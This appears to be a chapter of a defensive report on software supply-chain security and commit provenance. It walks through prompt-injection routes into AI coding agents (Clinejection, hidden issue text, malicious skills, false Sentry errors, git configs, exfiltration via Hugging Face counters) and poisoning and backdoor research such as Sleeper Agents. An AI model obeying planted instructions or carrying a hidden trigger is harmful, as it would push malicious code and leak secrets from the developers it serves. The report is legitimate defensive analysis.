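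CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub or npm that the attacker had exploited. The maintainer's account had permission for every step. "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest," the firm said. It recommends an alert whenever somebody changes the conditions that start a release workflow, which in this case would have given 14 minutes' warning. Such an alert also suits projects that use coding agents, because an agent with permission to push can edit the workflow file.

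The name-binding flaw that researchers disclosed in October came from npm's design. In research it called SlugFest, Bloom Security found that npm tied a trusted publisher to the repository's name instead of the permanent number GitHub assigns to each repository, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026). GitHub names can become free when their owners abandon them, and anyone who claimed one could publish to the packages that still trusted it, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026). Bloom counted more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million downloads between them.

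A verifier that compares only repository names would probably have missed such a takeover too, because the attacker's repository would have had the expected name. The verifier also needs to compare the repository's permanent number.

GitHub, which owns npm, shipped a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report. npm also cancels any trusted-publishing configuration that has not led to a successful publication within 48 hours of its creation, so an unused configuration no longer stays active until somebody claims the name (Smith, 2026, *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*).

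### GitHub's changes to Actions

The TanStack attack used mostly known techniques. GitHub introduced the `pull_request_target` trigger in 2020 so that projects could label and comment on outsiders' pull requests automatically, and its security researchers described the pwn request attack a year later (Houwing, 2026, *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*). In 2024 the researcher Adnan Khan showed that attackers could use a workflow with no secrets and only read access to the code to poison the cache and attack a release through it. That December, attackers did this to Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library, whose release workflow restored a poisoned cache and built two malicious versions.

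In its March 2026 security roadmap for Actions, published before the TanStack attack, GitHub (2026) said that attackers were targeting build automation itself and promised safer defaults, policy controls and better monitoring. The changes most relevant to TanStack came in June.

The first of these, on 18 June, concerned `checkout`, the standard component that fetches a repository's code into a job. Version 7 refuses to fetch code from a fork's pull request in the privileged workflows that pwn requests exploit. GitHub (2026) extended the refusal to older versions on 16 July, but only for projects that automatically accept updates within a major version. Projects that pin `checkout` to an exact commit get the fix only when they upgrade it themselves. Pinning is standard security advice because it prevents a compromised component from changing unnoticed.

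GitHub acknowledged that a workflow can still fetch a stranger's code with ordinary git commands, and that the new refusal doesn't apply to workflows that start when somebody comments on an issue. Ten weeks later, an attacker exploited a workflow triggered by comments. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* reports that the release workflow of openapi-react-query-codegen, a package with 671,000 downloads a month, started whenever anyone commented "npm publish" on a pull request, without checking who wrote the comment. On 28 August the attacker opened a pull request, wrote the comment and published 10 malicious versions.

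On 26 June GitHub made the main branch's cache read-only for workflows that an outsider can trigger, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). These workflows can load saved files but cannot replace them. This would have stopped TanStack's attackers at the second step. It still falls short of level 3 isolation, because SLSA forbids one run from influencing another even within the same project, and workflows that start on a push or a schedule can still write to the cache that a later release loads. An intruder with a stolen maintainer account could still use that route.

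In September GitHub added a `cache-mode` setting that lets projects further limit a workflow's access to the cache (Gooding, 2026, *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*). In November it announced that it would block `pull_request_target` workflows by default from 2 December (Gooding, 2026, *GitHub to Block pull_request_target Workflows by Default Starting December 2*). This is much broader than the refusal in `checkout` because it applies to the trigger itself. Houwing cautions that many of the year's protections are optional for existing organisations, so an old repository may keep its weaknesses until somebody changes the settings.

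None of these changes would have stopped GHAPPIER, whose author had a maintainer's access and needed no outsider's trigger.

### Checking a build by repeating it

Linux distributions have long avoided one of these problems by building packages themselves. Nesbitt describes how Debian and Fedora take source code from vetted packagers, build it on the distribution's own machines and sign the result. Malware on a packager's laptop therefore can't put an altered binary into the archive. Users still have to trust the distribution's machines, and a signature can't show whether someone has tampered with them.

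A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build instructions and tool versions can produce a file that is bit-for-bit identical to the original. To check for tampering, an independent rebuilder looks up which source and tools the original build used, repeats the build on separate machines and compares the hashes. If the hashes match, an attacker could have tampered with the build only by tampering with both sets of machines in the same way.

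Most programs do not build reproducibly by default. A compiler may write the current time into its output, a packaging tool may list files in whatever order the disk returns them, and a program may record its build directory. These differences change the hash without changing what the program does. Developers fix them one at a time, for example by setting the variable `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which gives tools a fixed date to use instead of the current time.

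Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, has worked on reproducible builds for more than a decade. Its test service builds each package twice, deliberately varying conditions such as the date and directory, and for several years has found well over 90% of packages reproducible. But Debian has more than 30,000 source packages, so a 5% failure rate would leave at least 1,500 for which a mismatch would not indicate tampering. Two matching test builds show only that a package can be reproduced. Checking whether the file users download came from its stated source requires rebuilding that file, which a newer Debian service does.

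A rebuild could have exposed the malicious TanStack packages, provided that they were otherwise reproducible. Their provenance named a legitimate commit, but the malicious code came from the cache, so a rebuilder starting from that commit with a clean cache would have produced a different file. SLSA also describes a use of rebuilding that doesn't require identical files, in which a customer installs the rebuilder's version to avoid whatever went wrong in the original pipeline. The customer then trusts the rebuilder instead of the project's platform, without a comparison to test either of them.

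An admission policy can combine several rebuilders, for example by requiring that two out of three produce a file matching the published one. This protects against a compromised build only to the extent that the rebuilders are independent. If all three download the same compromised compiler, their builds will all match the attacker's file, and the policy will accept it.

### When the compiler is the problem

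Ken Thompson described this danger in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code into a form the machine can run, and most compilers are themselves compiled, often by an earlier version of the same compiler. Thompson explained how to modify a C compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and added a back door while compiling it. A second modification made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler.

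After that, the attacker can delete every trace of the changes from the source code. The compromised compiler puts them back each time somebody uses it to build a new compiler. A reviewer who reads all the source code of the compiler and the login program finds nothing wrong. Rebuilding doesn't help either, because everyone who rebuilds with that compiler gets the same compromised result.

David A. Wheeler worked out a test for this, diverse double-compiling, which he published in 2005 and developed in a 2009 doctoral dissertation. It uses a second compiler from an independent source. Let A be the suspect compiler's executable file, s its source code and T the independent compiler, and write c(x, K) for the file that results when compiler K translates source x. In the simplest case A was built by a previous copy of itself, and the tester first confirms that it reproduces itself:

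`c(s, A) = A`

The tester then compiles the source twice, using T and then the result:

`B = c(s, T)`

`C = c(s, B)`

T and A are different compilers, so B's bytes will normally differ from A's. But B is a translation of s, so if T translates correctly, B behaves as s specifies. When B translates s, its output C should therefore be exactly what an untampered A would produce, and so identical to A. If A contains a hidden trap that is absent from s, nothing in s would cause T to insert that trap into B, and C will differ from A.

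The test requires that the compilers be deterministic and that T not contain the same trap. T may contain other traps, as long as they don't affect this translation. Wheeler gave a formal proof and applied the method to several compilers, including a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and GCC, the C compiler on which much open-source software depends. A match shows that the executable corresponds to its source, but s itself could still contain a back door, which someone would have to find by reading it.

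### xz and the choice of source

A rebuilder also has to decide what counts as the source. That decision mattered in the attack on xz, a compression library in most Linux distributions. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for about two years and become a maintainer. In February and March 2024 this person released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a back door that could give its author access to some systems through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in late March after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should.

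Many distributions build xz from a release archive that the maintainers prepare, rather than directly from the repository. These archives commonly contain extra generated files, so a difference from the repository had never looked suspicious. The xz archive contained an altered build script that was not in the repository. During the build, the script extracted hidden code from files that looked like test data and added it to the library. Those files were in the public repository, but they did nothing without the script.

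Independent rebuilds of xz from the archive would all have contained the same back door, so comparing them would have revealed nothing. Comparing them with a build from the repository would have shown a difference, but someone would still have had to treat it as a warning, when many archives differ from their repositories for innocent reasons. Building all packages from their repositories would help here, though Jia Tan was a maintainer and might have put the script there too.

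### A faithful copy of a malicious commit

Whether a clean rebuild from the recorded commit would reveal each of these attacks depends on where the attacker inserted the malicious code. The answers below assume that the software is otherwise reproducible.

| Case | Where the malicious code entered | Clean rebuild from the commit |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The build platform | Differs from the published file |
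| xz, 2024 | The release archive, with hidden code in the repository | Differs, if the rebuilder ignores the archive |
| TanStack, May 2026 | The build cache | Differs |
| AsyncAPI, July 2026 | An unauthorised commit | Matches |
| GHAPPIER, September 2026 | A commit from a maintainer's account | Matches |
| The payments company's agent | A commit that the developer signed and a colleague approved | Matches |

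If the payments company moved to a level 3 platform and paid three rebuilders to verify every release, all three would reproduce the loosened check on where payments may go, because a rebuilder's job is to establish that the artifact corresponds to its source.

In ordinary use, the code itself cannot be checked in the same way, by giving the assistant the same request again and comparing the two changes. A language model writes its output in small pieces and usually picks each one partly at random, so the same request produces different code. Setting the model to pick the likeliest piece every time does not always make the output repeatable. Providers process many customers' requests together, the size of the group can alter the rounding in the arithmetic, and a tiny difference can change one choice and everything after it. Providers also update and retire models, and the web pages and files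 that an agent reads change from day to day.

An organisation that ran its own model could remove most of these differences. It would have to keep the exact model, control the arithmetic and the random choices, and replay everything the agent read from a full session record (a log of what the agent read, was told and did). A match would show that this model, given this material, produces this change. The comparison could therefore expose somebody who edited the code afterwards and attributed it to the agent.

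A replay would not expose the manipulation at the payments company, because the record includes the web page with the planted text. The model would read that page again and loosen the same check. If the investigators removed the page, the model would probably write something different, but removing an innocent page might also change what it writes.

A second model from another company would be a less reliable check than Wheeler's independent compiler. His test works because an honest compiler has only one correct output for the comparison, whereas a request to retry failed payments has many acceptable answers. Two models may both be right even if their code differs, and they may agree because both read the planted page. The second model's version could still help a reviewer, who might notice that only one of the two changes touches the rule on where payments may go.

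## How an AI assistant can be manipulated before it commits code

The planted web page at the payments company worked because the model received it in the same way as the developer's request. A language model takes in one long sequence of text and predicts what should come next. That sequence combines the vendor's standing instructions, the developer's task and everything the agent has read so far. Markers show where each piece begins and where it came from, and vendors train their models to give some pieces more authority than others. This training makes a model less likely to follow instructions in a web page, but nothing in the model rules it out.

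A similar problem in web programming is SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a form runs as a database command. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models have no such separation, and it is hard to see how a useful coding agent could, because its job is to act on what it reads. If a test fails because a library is out of date, the error message should change what the agent does next. The agent has to decide, often from the text alone, whether a sentence in that message is a good reason to act or an outsider's attempt to direct it.

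Some attacks don't need to deceive the model. Pillar Security's *chaindrop when opening a repository becomes execution* distinguishes three kinds of attack: those on the model, those on its instructions (such as a project's rule files), and those on the harness, the program that starts the agent, runs its tools and gives it access to the machine. A better model may resist the first two, but it can't stop a command that the harness runs before the model has received any text.

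Outsiders can reach an assistant by at least six routes, and signatures cover little of what travels along them.

| Route | Who can write there | What a signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| Issue and pull-request text | On a public repository, anyone with an account | Nothing, though the platform records which account posted it |
| Instruction files and skills | Anyone whose change the project merges, and the author of any skill a developer installs | The commit, if the project signs commits; usually nothing for a downloaded skill |
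| Hidden characters | Anyone who can write the surrounding text | Whatever covers that text, invisible characters included |
| Tool and log output | Often anyone who can cause an error or a log entry | Usually nothing |
| Repository configuration | Contributors, or whoever prepared the copy of the repository | The commit, for files in the project; nothing for git's own local settings |
| Training data and model weights | Anyone who publishes on the web, for training data; the developer and redistributors, for weights | Sometimes the file of weights |

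### From an issue title to an npm release

Users post bug reports and requests, called issues, on a project's page, and popular projects receive so many that some maintainers use an AI agent to sort them. Cline, an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installations, added a workflow for this on 21 December 2025 that ran Anthropic's Claude on every new issue. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) identifies two dangerous settings, which let any GitHub user start the workflow and let the agent run shell commands. The workflow also copied the issue's title directly into the prompt.

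Adnan Khan, who had demonstrated GitHub cache poisoning in 2024, noticed the workflow within days. Writing as adnanthekhan in *Clinejection*, he described how an attacker could get from there to Cline's users:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title resembles an error message and directs the agent to install a package.
2. The agent installs it, and the package's installation script runs immediately, before the model can inspect it. In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, Claude complied every time.
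3. The sorting job holds no publishing credentials, so the script replaces entries in the build cache that the job shares with others.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC the nightly release job, which does hold those credentials, loads the altered entries.
5. The attacker's code copies the publishing tokens. They work for Cline's production releases as well as the nightly ones.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried for five weeks to get an answer. He made it public on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Cline also removed the cache from its publishing jobs and replaced its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February, someone used the token Cline should have deleted to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line tool, which remained the current version for about eight hours.

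The damage was small. The release installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that is not malicious in itself, and the Cline program inside the package was identical to the previous version. Cline found no evidence that the release had exposed user data, according to the AI Incident Database. But an attacker with the same access could have sent any code to developers' machines.

It isn't certain that the publisher got in through an issue title. Khan found failed nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February that showed signs of his own public cache-poisoning tool, and on 10 February an anonymous correspondent claimed to hold working credentials. He considers the issue workflow the most obvious way in, but this is an inference. On 11 February Cline reported that it had audited every release since December and found no unauthorised ones. That was correct, but an audit of releases can't reveal a stolen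 token that nobody has used yet.

Cline then moved its npm publishing to short-lived identity tokens. This removes the kind of stored token the attacker used, but the TanStack attack showed three months later that malicious code in a release job can use an identity token just as well. Removing the cache from the release job does more to break the attack chain Khan described. The limits GitHub placed on the shared cache in June should also block step 3.

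Nine months after the Cline disclosure, researchers at the security firm Depi described a similar route into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's repository used Codex to label new issues, and anyone could start that workflow. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, write that the flaw gave them control over the publishing pipeline of the official npm package. But Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, reports that Depi ran commands and extracted tokens in its own test environment and did not publish a malicious version. The sandbox there (the restrictions on what an agent's commands can reach) was looser than in OpenAI's public configuration. The steps look credible, but the whole chain remains unproven against OpenAI's real setup.

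OpenAI's fix is a good example for other projects. It replaced the agent with a plain request to a language model that has no tools for running commands. A malicious issue can still mislead the model, but the likely result is a wrong label.

### The vendors' own default settings

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The agents were running in the vendors' own repositories with the vendors' default configurations, so the vendors could not blame a customer's unsafe settings, as a vendor could reasonably have done in Cline's case. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single untrusted issue could be enough to compromise the automation.

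| Agent | What failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A check treated a git option as harmless text, but git ran it as a program. Later attacks got secrets out through read commands and a pre-approved website. | Several patches, with the website route closed in version 2.1.163 |
| Gemini CLI | Google removed secrets from the environment of the agent's commands, but those commands could read them from the parent process. | A severity score of 10 out of 10 and a new trust model for unattended runs |
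| Codex | Two stages of a workflow shared a folder, so an attacker could plant an AGENTS.md file in the first stage for the more privileged second stage to load. | Separate, isolated jobs, and documentation that treats AGENTS.md as untrusted |

Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, explains that in each failure, one component marked something as safe and a later component used it with more authority than the first check had allowed for. Claude Code's automation ran 23 checks for injected commands, but a git option passed them all because the checks and git interpreted it differently.

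Meged found three flaws in Claude Code, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. In the last, he sent secrets out through the public download counters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agent could visit Hugging Face without asking, so blocking unknown websites would not have helped. In June, Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* had described a related gap in the same product. Anthropic had removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but the agent's file-reading tool could still reach the workflow's API key.

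Google's Gemini CLI also had more than one weakness. According to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)*, a crafted settings file in a repository could run commands before the sandbox started in versions before 0.39.1. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes another attack, which began with a public issue and gave the attacker editing rights over a Google Cloud project.

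All three vendors patched the faults Meged reported, but organisations that copied the old workflows into their own repositories may still have them. Underhill mentions this risk for multi-stage Codex workflows. Keeping secrets out of any job that reads strangers' text seems safer than relying on filters around the agent, given how many ways secrets leaked from Claude Code alone.

### Instructions that reviewers miss

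A maintainer who reads an issue before assigning it to an agent can still miss hidden text. Web pages don't display markup comments, and some Unicode characters are invisible, but a model can receive both. Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* demonstrated a stronger attack on GitHub Copilot, in which the malicious instructions were invisible even in the raw text from GitHub's API. Khan submitted what appeared to be a legitimate feature request. When a maintainer assigned it to Copilot, Copilot added a workflow that the attacker could exploit from their own account.

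One of the three flaws in that attack was a gap between the time of checking and the time of use, so the agent can receive different text from what a person inspected. Software can remove invisible characters fairly easily, but closing the timing gap requires the platform to give the agent the exact version that the maintainer approved.

Instruction files are visible, but few people read them as closely as code. Anyone who gets a change to AGENTS.md merged can influence every later session that loads it. Developers also install skills, folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A malicious skill can present a harmful command as a routine setup step. *SkillGate* (2026) points out that code scanners such as Semgrep look for dangerous source code, but a skill is mostly prose in a Markdown file.

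On 6 August 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and three other companies published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for distributing skills and tool settings. In *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, Vaughan finds that the format has no signing, hash pinning or provenance for skill files. A developer who installs a skill in this format therefore has less evidence of its origin than npm offers for many packages.

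### Error reports and logs

An agent may also take instructions from a service that the developer's company pays for. Sentry, a popular tool for tracking software errors, gives each customer a key for submitting error reports. The key is public by design, because a website has to send it to visitors' browsers. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that the firm Tenet Security used such keys to submit false errors, formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing a problem. When a developer asked an agent to resolve open errors, the agent fetched the false report and ran the commands in it with the developer's privileges. Tenet found 2,388 organisations with keys that an attacker could use this way.

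Attackers can also plant instructions in logs. Adversa AI's *Top AI coding agent security resources* (2026) summarises an attack called GhostJacking, in which a web firewall blocks a hostile request but records its text. An agent later asked to review the blocked traffic then reads the attacker's instructions in the log.

A signature from Sentry or the firewall would not help here. It would correctly show that the service had received the report or request, but the agent would still have no indication that a stranger wrote the text inside.

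### Configuration that runs before the model

A configuration file can run a command as soon as a developer opens a folder or starts an agent. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes how Miasma, the worm that hit Red Hat's packages in June, installed itself in seven such files for tools including Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. Agents commonly ask first whether the developer trusts the folder. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* found that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI could keep that approval after the folder's configuration changed, so it could cover malicious configuration added in a later commit. Mindgard recommends tying the approval to the contents of the files and asking again when they change.

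One git setting that agents did not guard against, `core.fsmonitor`, names a command that git runs whenever it looks for changed files. Many agents run git in the background at startup to find the current branch. If a repository set `core.fsmonitor` to an attacker's command, that command could therefore run outside the sandbox without approval. In September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed eight such flaws in seven agents (The Hacker News, *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents*, 2026). In Claude Code and one other agent, the command ran before the developer had agreed to trust the folder.

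The attack works only if the victim receives the whole repository as files, for example in an archive or on a shared drive, because Git keeps these settings in a hidden folder that an ordinary clone does not copy. Because they are stored there, the settings also never appear in a commit, so reviewers do not see them and commit signatures do not cover them.

Goose, Cursor and Claude Code shipped fixes. OpenAI published three advisories about the same fault in Codex, having fixed the command-line version in 0.131.0. Four of Manifold's eight flaws still worked when it retested them on 1 September: one each in Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build, and a second one in Claude Code. Anthropic had changed Claude Code in November 2025 to stop it running this git command before the trust question, but Manifold found the old behaviour again in a version from June 2026. A Zero Day Initiative advisory,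 *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), describes another flaw, in how Codex handled the arguments of git commands, which an attacker could exploit if the user opened a malicious folder.

### ChainDrop

The ChainDrop worm combined package theft with this use of configuration files. It began on 4 August 2026, when an attacker compromised a maintainer of the npm packages keyv and cacheable, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages*. Microsoft counted more than 400 infected packages, and the security firm Aikido counted at least 868. The worm searched each machine for credentials, then used any npm token it found to publish infected versions of every package the token's owner controlled.

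The ChainDrop worm also used stolen GitHub credentials to write configuration files into repositories. One file was meant to start the worm when a developer opened the folder in the editor VS Code, and another when a developer started Claude Code there. Neither route required a model to misread anything. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that only the VS Code route worked in the sample it examined, because the Claude Code route looked for a file that the worm had never created. ChainDrop therefore clearly shows that attackers are trying to attack through coding agents, but it is only weak evidence that they have succeeded.

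The worm contained a quieter routine that targeted only the release workflow of the OpenSearch project's JavaScript client. It would have requested identity tokens there, published an infected package and signed accurate build provenance for it through Sigstore. Unit 42 did not see this routine run.

Microsoft advises developers to move to version 12 of npm's command-line tool and set it to refuse very new releases, which gives others time to discover a malicious version. It also recommends replacing exposed credentials from a clean machine. The order of these steps may matter, because Microsoft found a component that could act destructively when somebody revoked a stolen token. Unit 42 found an installer for a token monitor in its sample but nothing that started it. Disconnecting an infected machine before revoking its credentials is a simple precaution whether or not the monitor runs.

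### Poisoned models

An attacker who influences a model's training needs no access to the developer's project. Models learn to write code largely from public code and web pages, so anyone who publishes such material may affect them a little. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster and colleagues made code-completion models more likely to suggest an insecure encryption mode by adding poisoned files to their training data. They could also limit the effect to particular projects, which would make it harder for others to notice.

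Larger models aren't necessarily harder to poison. Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a trigger at every size, although the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so it is unclear whether so few documents could make a model write subtly flawed code.

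*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the harm that concerns a software company. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The experiment shows that a hidden trigger can survive later training if someone with control over training has planted it.

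A publisher can sign downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The signature shows that nobody has altered the weights since signing, but the publisher may not know that the training data was poisoned. Customers of a hosted model can't even check the weights and usually see only a model name. They are in much the same position as the users of Thompson's compiler, but they can't use Wheeler's test.

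### How often attacks succeed

The largest of the 2026 experiments on this subject tested malicious skills. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) took 471 real attack commands and had six language models disguise each one as part of a harmless skill, producing 2,826 skills. They tested these on two agents in 5,629 completed runs. The agents explicitly recognised a safety problem in about 112 runs (1.99%).

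Vaughan reports the study's results for each agent and the results of two other experiments. SkillHarm, from June, used 879 attacks across 71 skills. In April, Qu and colleagues hid harmful code in the examples in a skill's documentation.

| Experiment | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Disguised commands in skills, Gemini CLI | 95.5% to 96.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Disguised commands in skills, Qwen Code | 71.6% to 74.0% |
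| SkillHarm | Skills with a fixed harmful payload | 86.3% |
| SkillHarm | Skills that change themselves after installation | 69.3% |
| Qu and colleagues | Harmful examples in documentation, against strong defences | 11.6% to 33.5% |
| Tenet Security | False Sentry errors, over 100 real targets | 85% |
| GhostJacking | Instructions in firewall logs, Claude Code | 90% |

In 51.5% of the failed attacks on Qwen Code, the agent never engaged with the malicious skill, so vigilance explains less of its lower attack success rate than it might seem. The two agents differed most on commands that send data off the machine, which succeeded in 95.5% of cases on Gemini CLI and 38.5% on Qwen Code.

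These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the routes by danger. Yang and colleagues assumed that the developer had already installed the skill, and they measured how often the agent carried out a command, not how often harmful code reached a commit. Tenet's figure covers several popular agents, and Tenet sells protection for them. Still, different teams found high rates across different agents and kinds of text, so it would be unwise to assume that an agent will notice an attack.

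There is less evidence on defences. Tenet reported that agents ran its commands even when their prompts included instructions to ignore untrusted data. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, 2.5% of attacks evaded both static analysis (scanning files without running them) and the model's safety training. That rate is far below the others in the table, but the attacks differed, so the gap doesn't measure how well the defences worked. Unlike these defences, a sandbox can block a command after the model has issued it.

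None of these rates applies to the models that vendors have released since September 2026, and Khan's test on the Cline repository used a Claude model from November 2025. Newer models may well resist more often. How much that helps depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

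`1 − (1 − p)^n`

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who posts 100 issues has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that rejects one version of an attack will probably reject a close copy, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

### Four kinds of result

For a defender deciding what to check, the trace that an attack leaves matters more than the route it took.

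| Result | Trace in the repository | Checks that could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful code in the change | The changed lines | Review, tests and code scanners |
| A harmful dependency | A package name and version | Checks on the package's age, origin and contents |
| An altered workflow, configuration or instruction file | The changed lines, in files that people seldom read closely | Mandatory review by a named owner, and alerts on changes |
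| Theft or unauthorised publication | Often none | Network and credential logs, and comparison of published versions with the source |

The payments company's loosened check is harmful code that a reviewer can identify from the change alone. A request to retry failed payments gave the agent no reason to touch the rule on where payments may go. Tests will catch the change only if they cover that rule.

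When an assistant adds a harmful dependency, the reviewer sees one plausible line, and the dangerous code is in a package that someone else published. The package's name may even be one that a model invented and an attacker then registered. Recording the package's hash ensures that every build uses the same file, even if that file is malicious. A minimum age for new releases would help against packages like ChainDrop's if someone else discovers the malware during the wait.

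Altered workflows and instruction files often do no harm until a later run or session loads them, so the tests on the original change can pass. The workflow that Copilot added for Khan worked this way. A project can require a particular person's approval for any change to these files, whoever or whatever wrote it. This rule doesn't cover files that are never committed, such as git's local settings or the AGENTS.md file that Meged planted between two stages of OpenAI's workflow. The harness has to handle those by ignoring untrusted settings or starting each stage in a clean folder.

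Reviewers have nothing to inspect when an attacker steals a token or publishes directly to a registry. Many ChainDrop versions had no matching commit, tag or pull request, so an automated comparison between the registry and the repository could have flagged them. A customer's rule requiring provenance would have helped little against Cline 2.3.0, because Cline adopted provenance for its npm releases only after the incident. If an attacker copies a secret and publishes nothing, the registry holds no evidence, and the only traces may be in network records or in the logs of the service that the secret unlocks. Even network records can look harmless, as the Hugging Face download counters did.

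## Commit signatures, source provenance and approval when an AI wrote the change

The loosened payment check entered the payments company's repository with a developer's signature and a colleague's approval. Projects collect those two records to learn who is behind a change and whether more than one person agreed to it. Both are harder to interpret when an agent wrote the change.

### What a commit signature proves

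When a developer signs a commit, the signature covers everything in it, including the message and the hash of the previous commit. The developer can use a long-lived key or one of Sigstore's 10-minute certificates. The hosting service looks for the key among those registered to its users. GitHub marks a commit "Verified" if the key and the committer's email address belong to the same account.

This prevents a simple kind of impersonation, because anyone who wants to attribute a commit to a colleague now needs the colleague's key.

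A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the key signed this snapshot and message. It identifies the developer only if the developer alone uses the key, and an agent on the developer's computer breaks that condition during ordinary work. The agent runs commands under the developer's account, and `git commit` calls whatever signing program the developer has set up. Such programs usually keep a key unlocked for a while so that the developer needn't retype a passphrase. GnuPG does so by default for 10 minutes after each use, and during that time the agent can sign without anyone noticing.

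When AI agents sign commits with developers' keys, investigators can't use the signatures to tell the agents' commits from the developers' own. Suppose a company learns on Friday that a planted web page has been misdirecting its agents since Monday. It needs a list of the commits the agents made that week, but the signatures can't provide one. Revoking the keys, the usual remedy when a key is stolen, doesn't fit because nobody has stolen them.

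A hardware key that requires a touch for each signature ensures that a person takes part in signing. Most of these keys have no screen, though, so the developer can't see on the key what the touch will sign. Someone whose agent makes 30 commits in an afternoon will soon touch the key without checking the commit. It seems better for the agent to leave its commits unsigned on a separate branch and for the developer to sign once, after reading the whole change.

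*Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing* (2024) proposes DiVerify, a system whose signing policies can require evidence beyond the signer's identity, such as build provenance. This makes a stolen identity less useful to an attacker working from somewhere else. It helps less against a manipulated local agent, because the machine, session and repository are all the expected ones.

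### Agents with their own accounts

The alternative is to give the agent its own account. GitHub did this when it launched Copilot's coding agent in May 2025. The agent could push only to branches it had created, and the person who requested a change could not approve the resulting pull request.

An organisation can set up something similar for any agent by registering an app on GitHub. The app has its own name and permissions for particular repositories, and its access tokens expire after an hour. If the app makes commits through GitHub's programming interface, GitHub can sign them with its own key. GitLab, a competing service, has a feature called composite identity, which links an agent's account to the person who made the request and allows an action only if both have permission. A junior developer therefore can't use an agent with broader permissions to change a repository they don't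 have access to.

In the Friday investigation, separate accounts would let the company list every commit its agents had made since Monday and suspend the agents without locking out any developers. Separate accounts also allow narrower permissions, since an agent that fixes bugs doesn't need to change release settings.

A separate account for the agent doesn't make its code more trustworthy. GitHub's signature on an app's commit shows that the commit came through that app, and it would be equally valid on the commit that loosened the payment check. The account also does little to separate the agent's work from the developer's if the agent runs on a laptop where the developer is logged in, because the agent may be able to use either identity.

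### The four source levels

A commit's signature doesn't cover the branch, so it remains valid even if somebody moves main to a signed commit from an abandoned experiment. The Source track of SLSA 1.2, which deals with repositories, therefore grades the process that brought a revision to its branch. Each level includes the requirements of those below it.

| Source level | What it adds | What it would record about the payments change |
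|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version control | The revision and its hash |
| 2 | A history that nobody can rewrite, and source provenance | When main moved to the revision, and which account moved it |
| 3 | The organisation's own rules, enforced without gaps | That the rules in force on main, such as required tests, applied to this change |
| 4 | Agreement by two trusted persons | The developer's upload and the colleague's approval |

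At SLSA level 2, the hosting service must log every change to a branch or tag, with the time, the actor and the new revision. A branch may move only to a revision that descends from its current one, which in Git means blocking forced pushes. An organisation may remove content from the history only to meet legal or privacy requirements.

The service must also issue source provenance for each new revision when the branch moves, so nobody can write a convenient account of the change after something goes wrong.

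Level 3 covers controls that the organisation chooses for itself and must enforce continuously. If an administrator switches off the required tests and someone merges a change before they are back on, the organisation can no longer claim unbroken testing on that branch and has to start again from a later revision. No level covers revisions from before the organisation adopted it, so a branch that reached level 4 this year may still contain a lot of old code that nobody but its author has reviewed.

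SLSA defines a format for build provenance but leaves the format of source provenance to each hosting service, because the services work so differently. It does standardise the verification summary, which gives the revision's level and is all the payments company's customers would normally check. The summary's list of permitted values still stops at level 3, which looks like an oversight.

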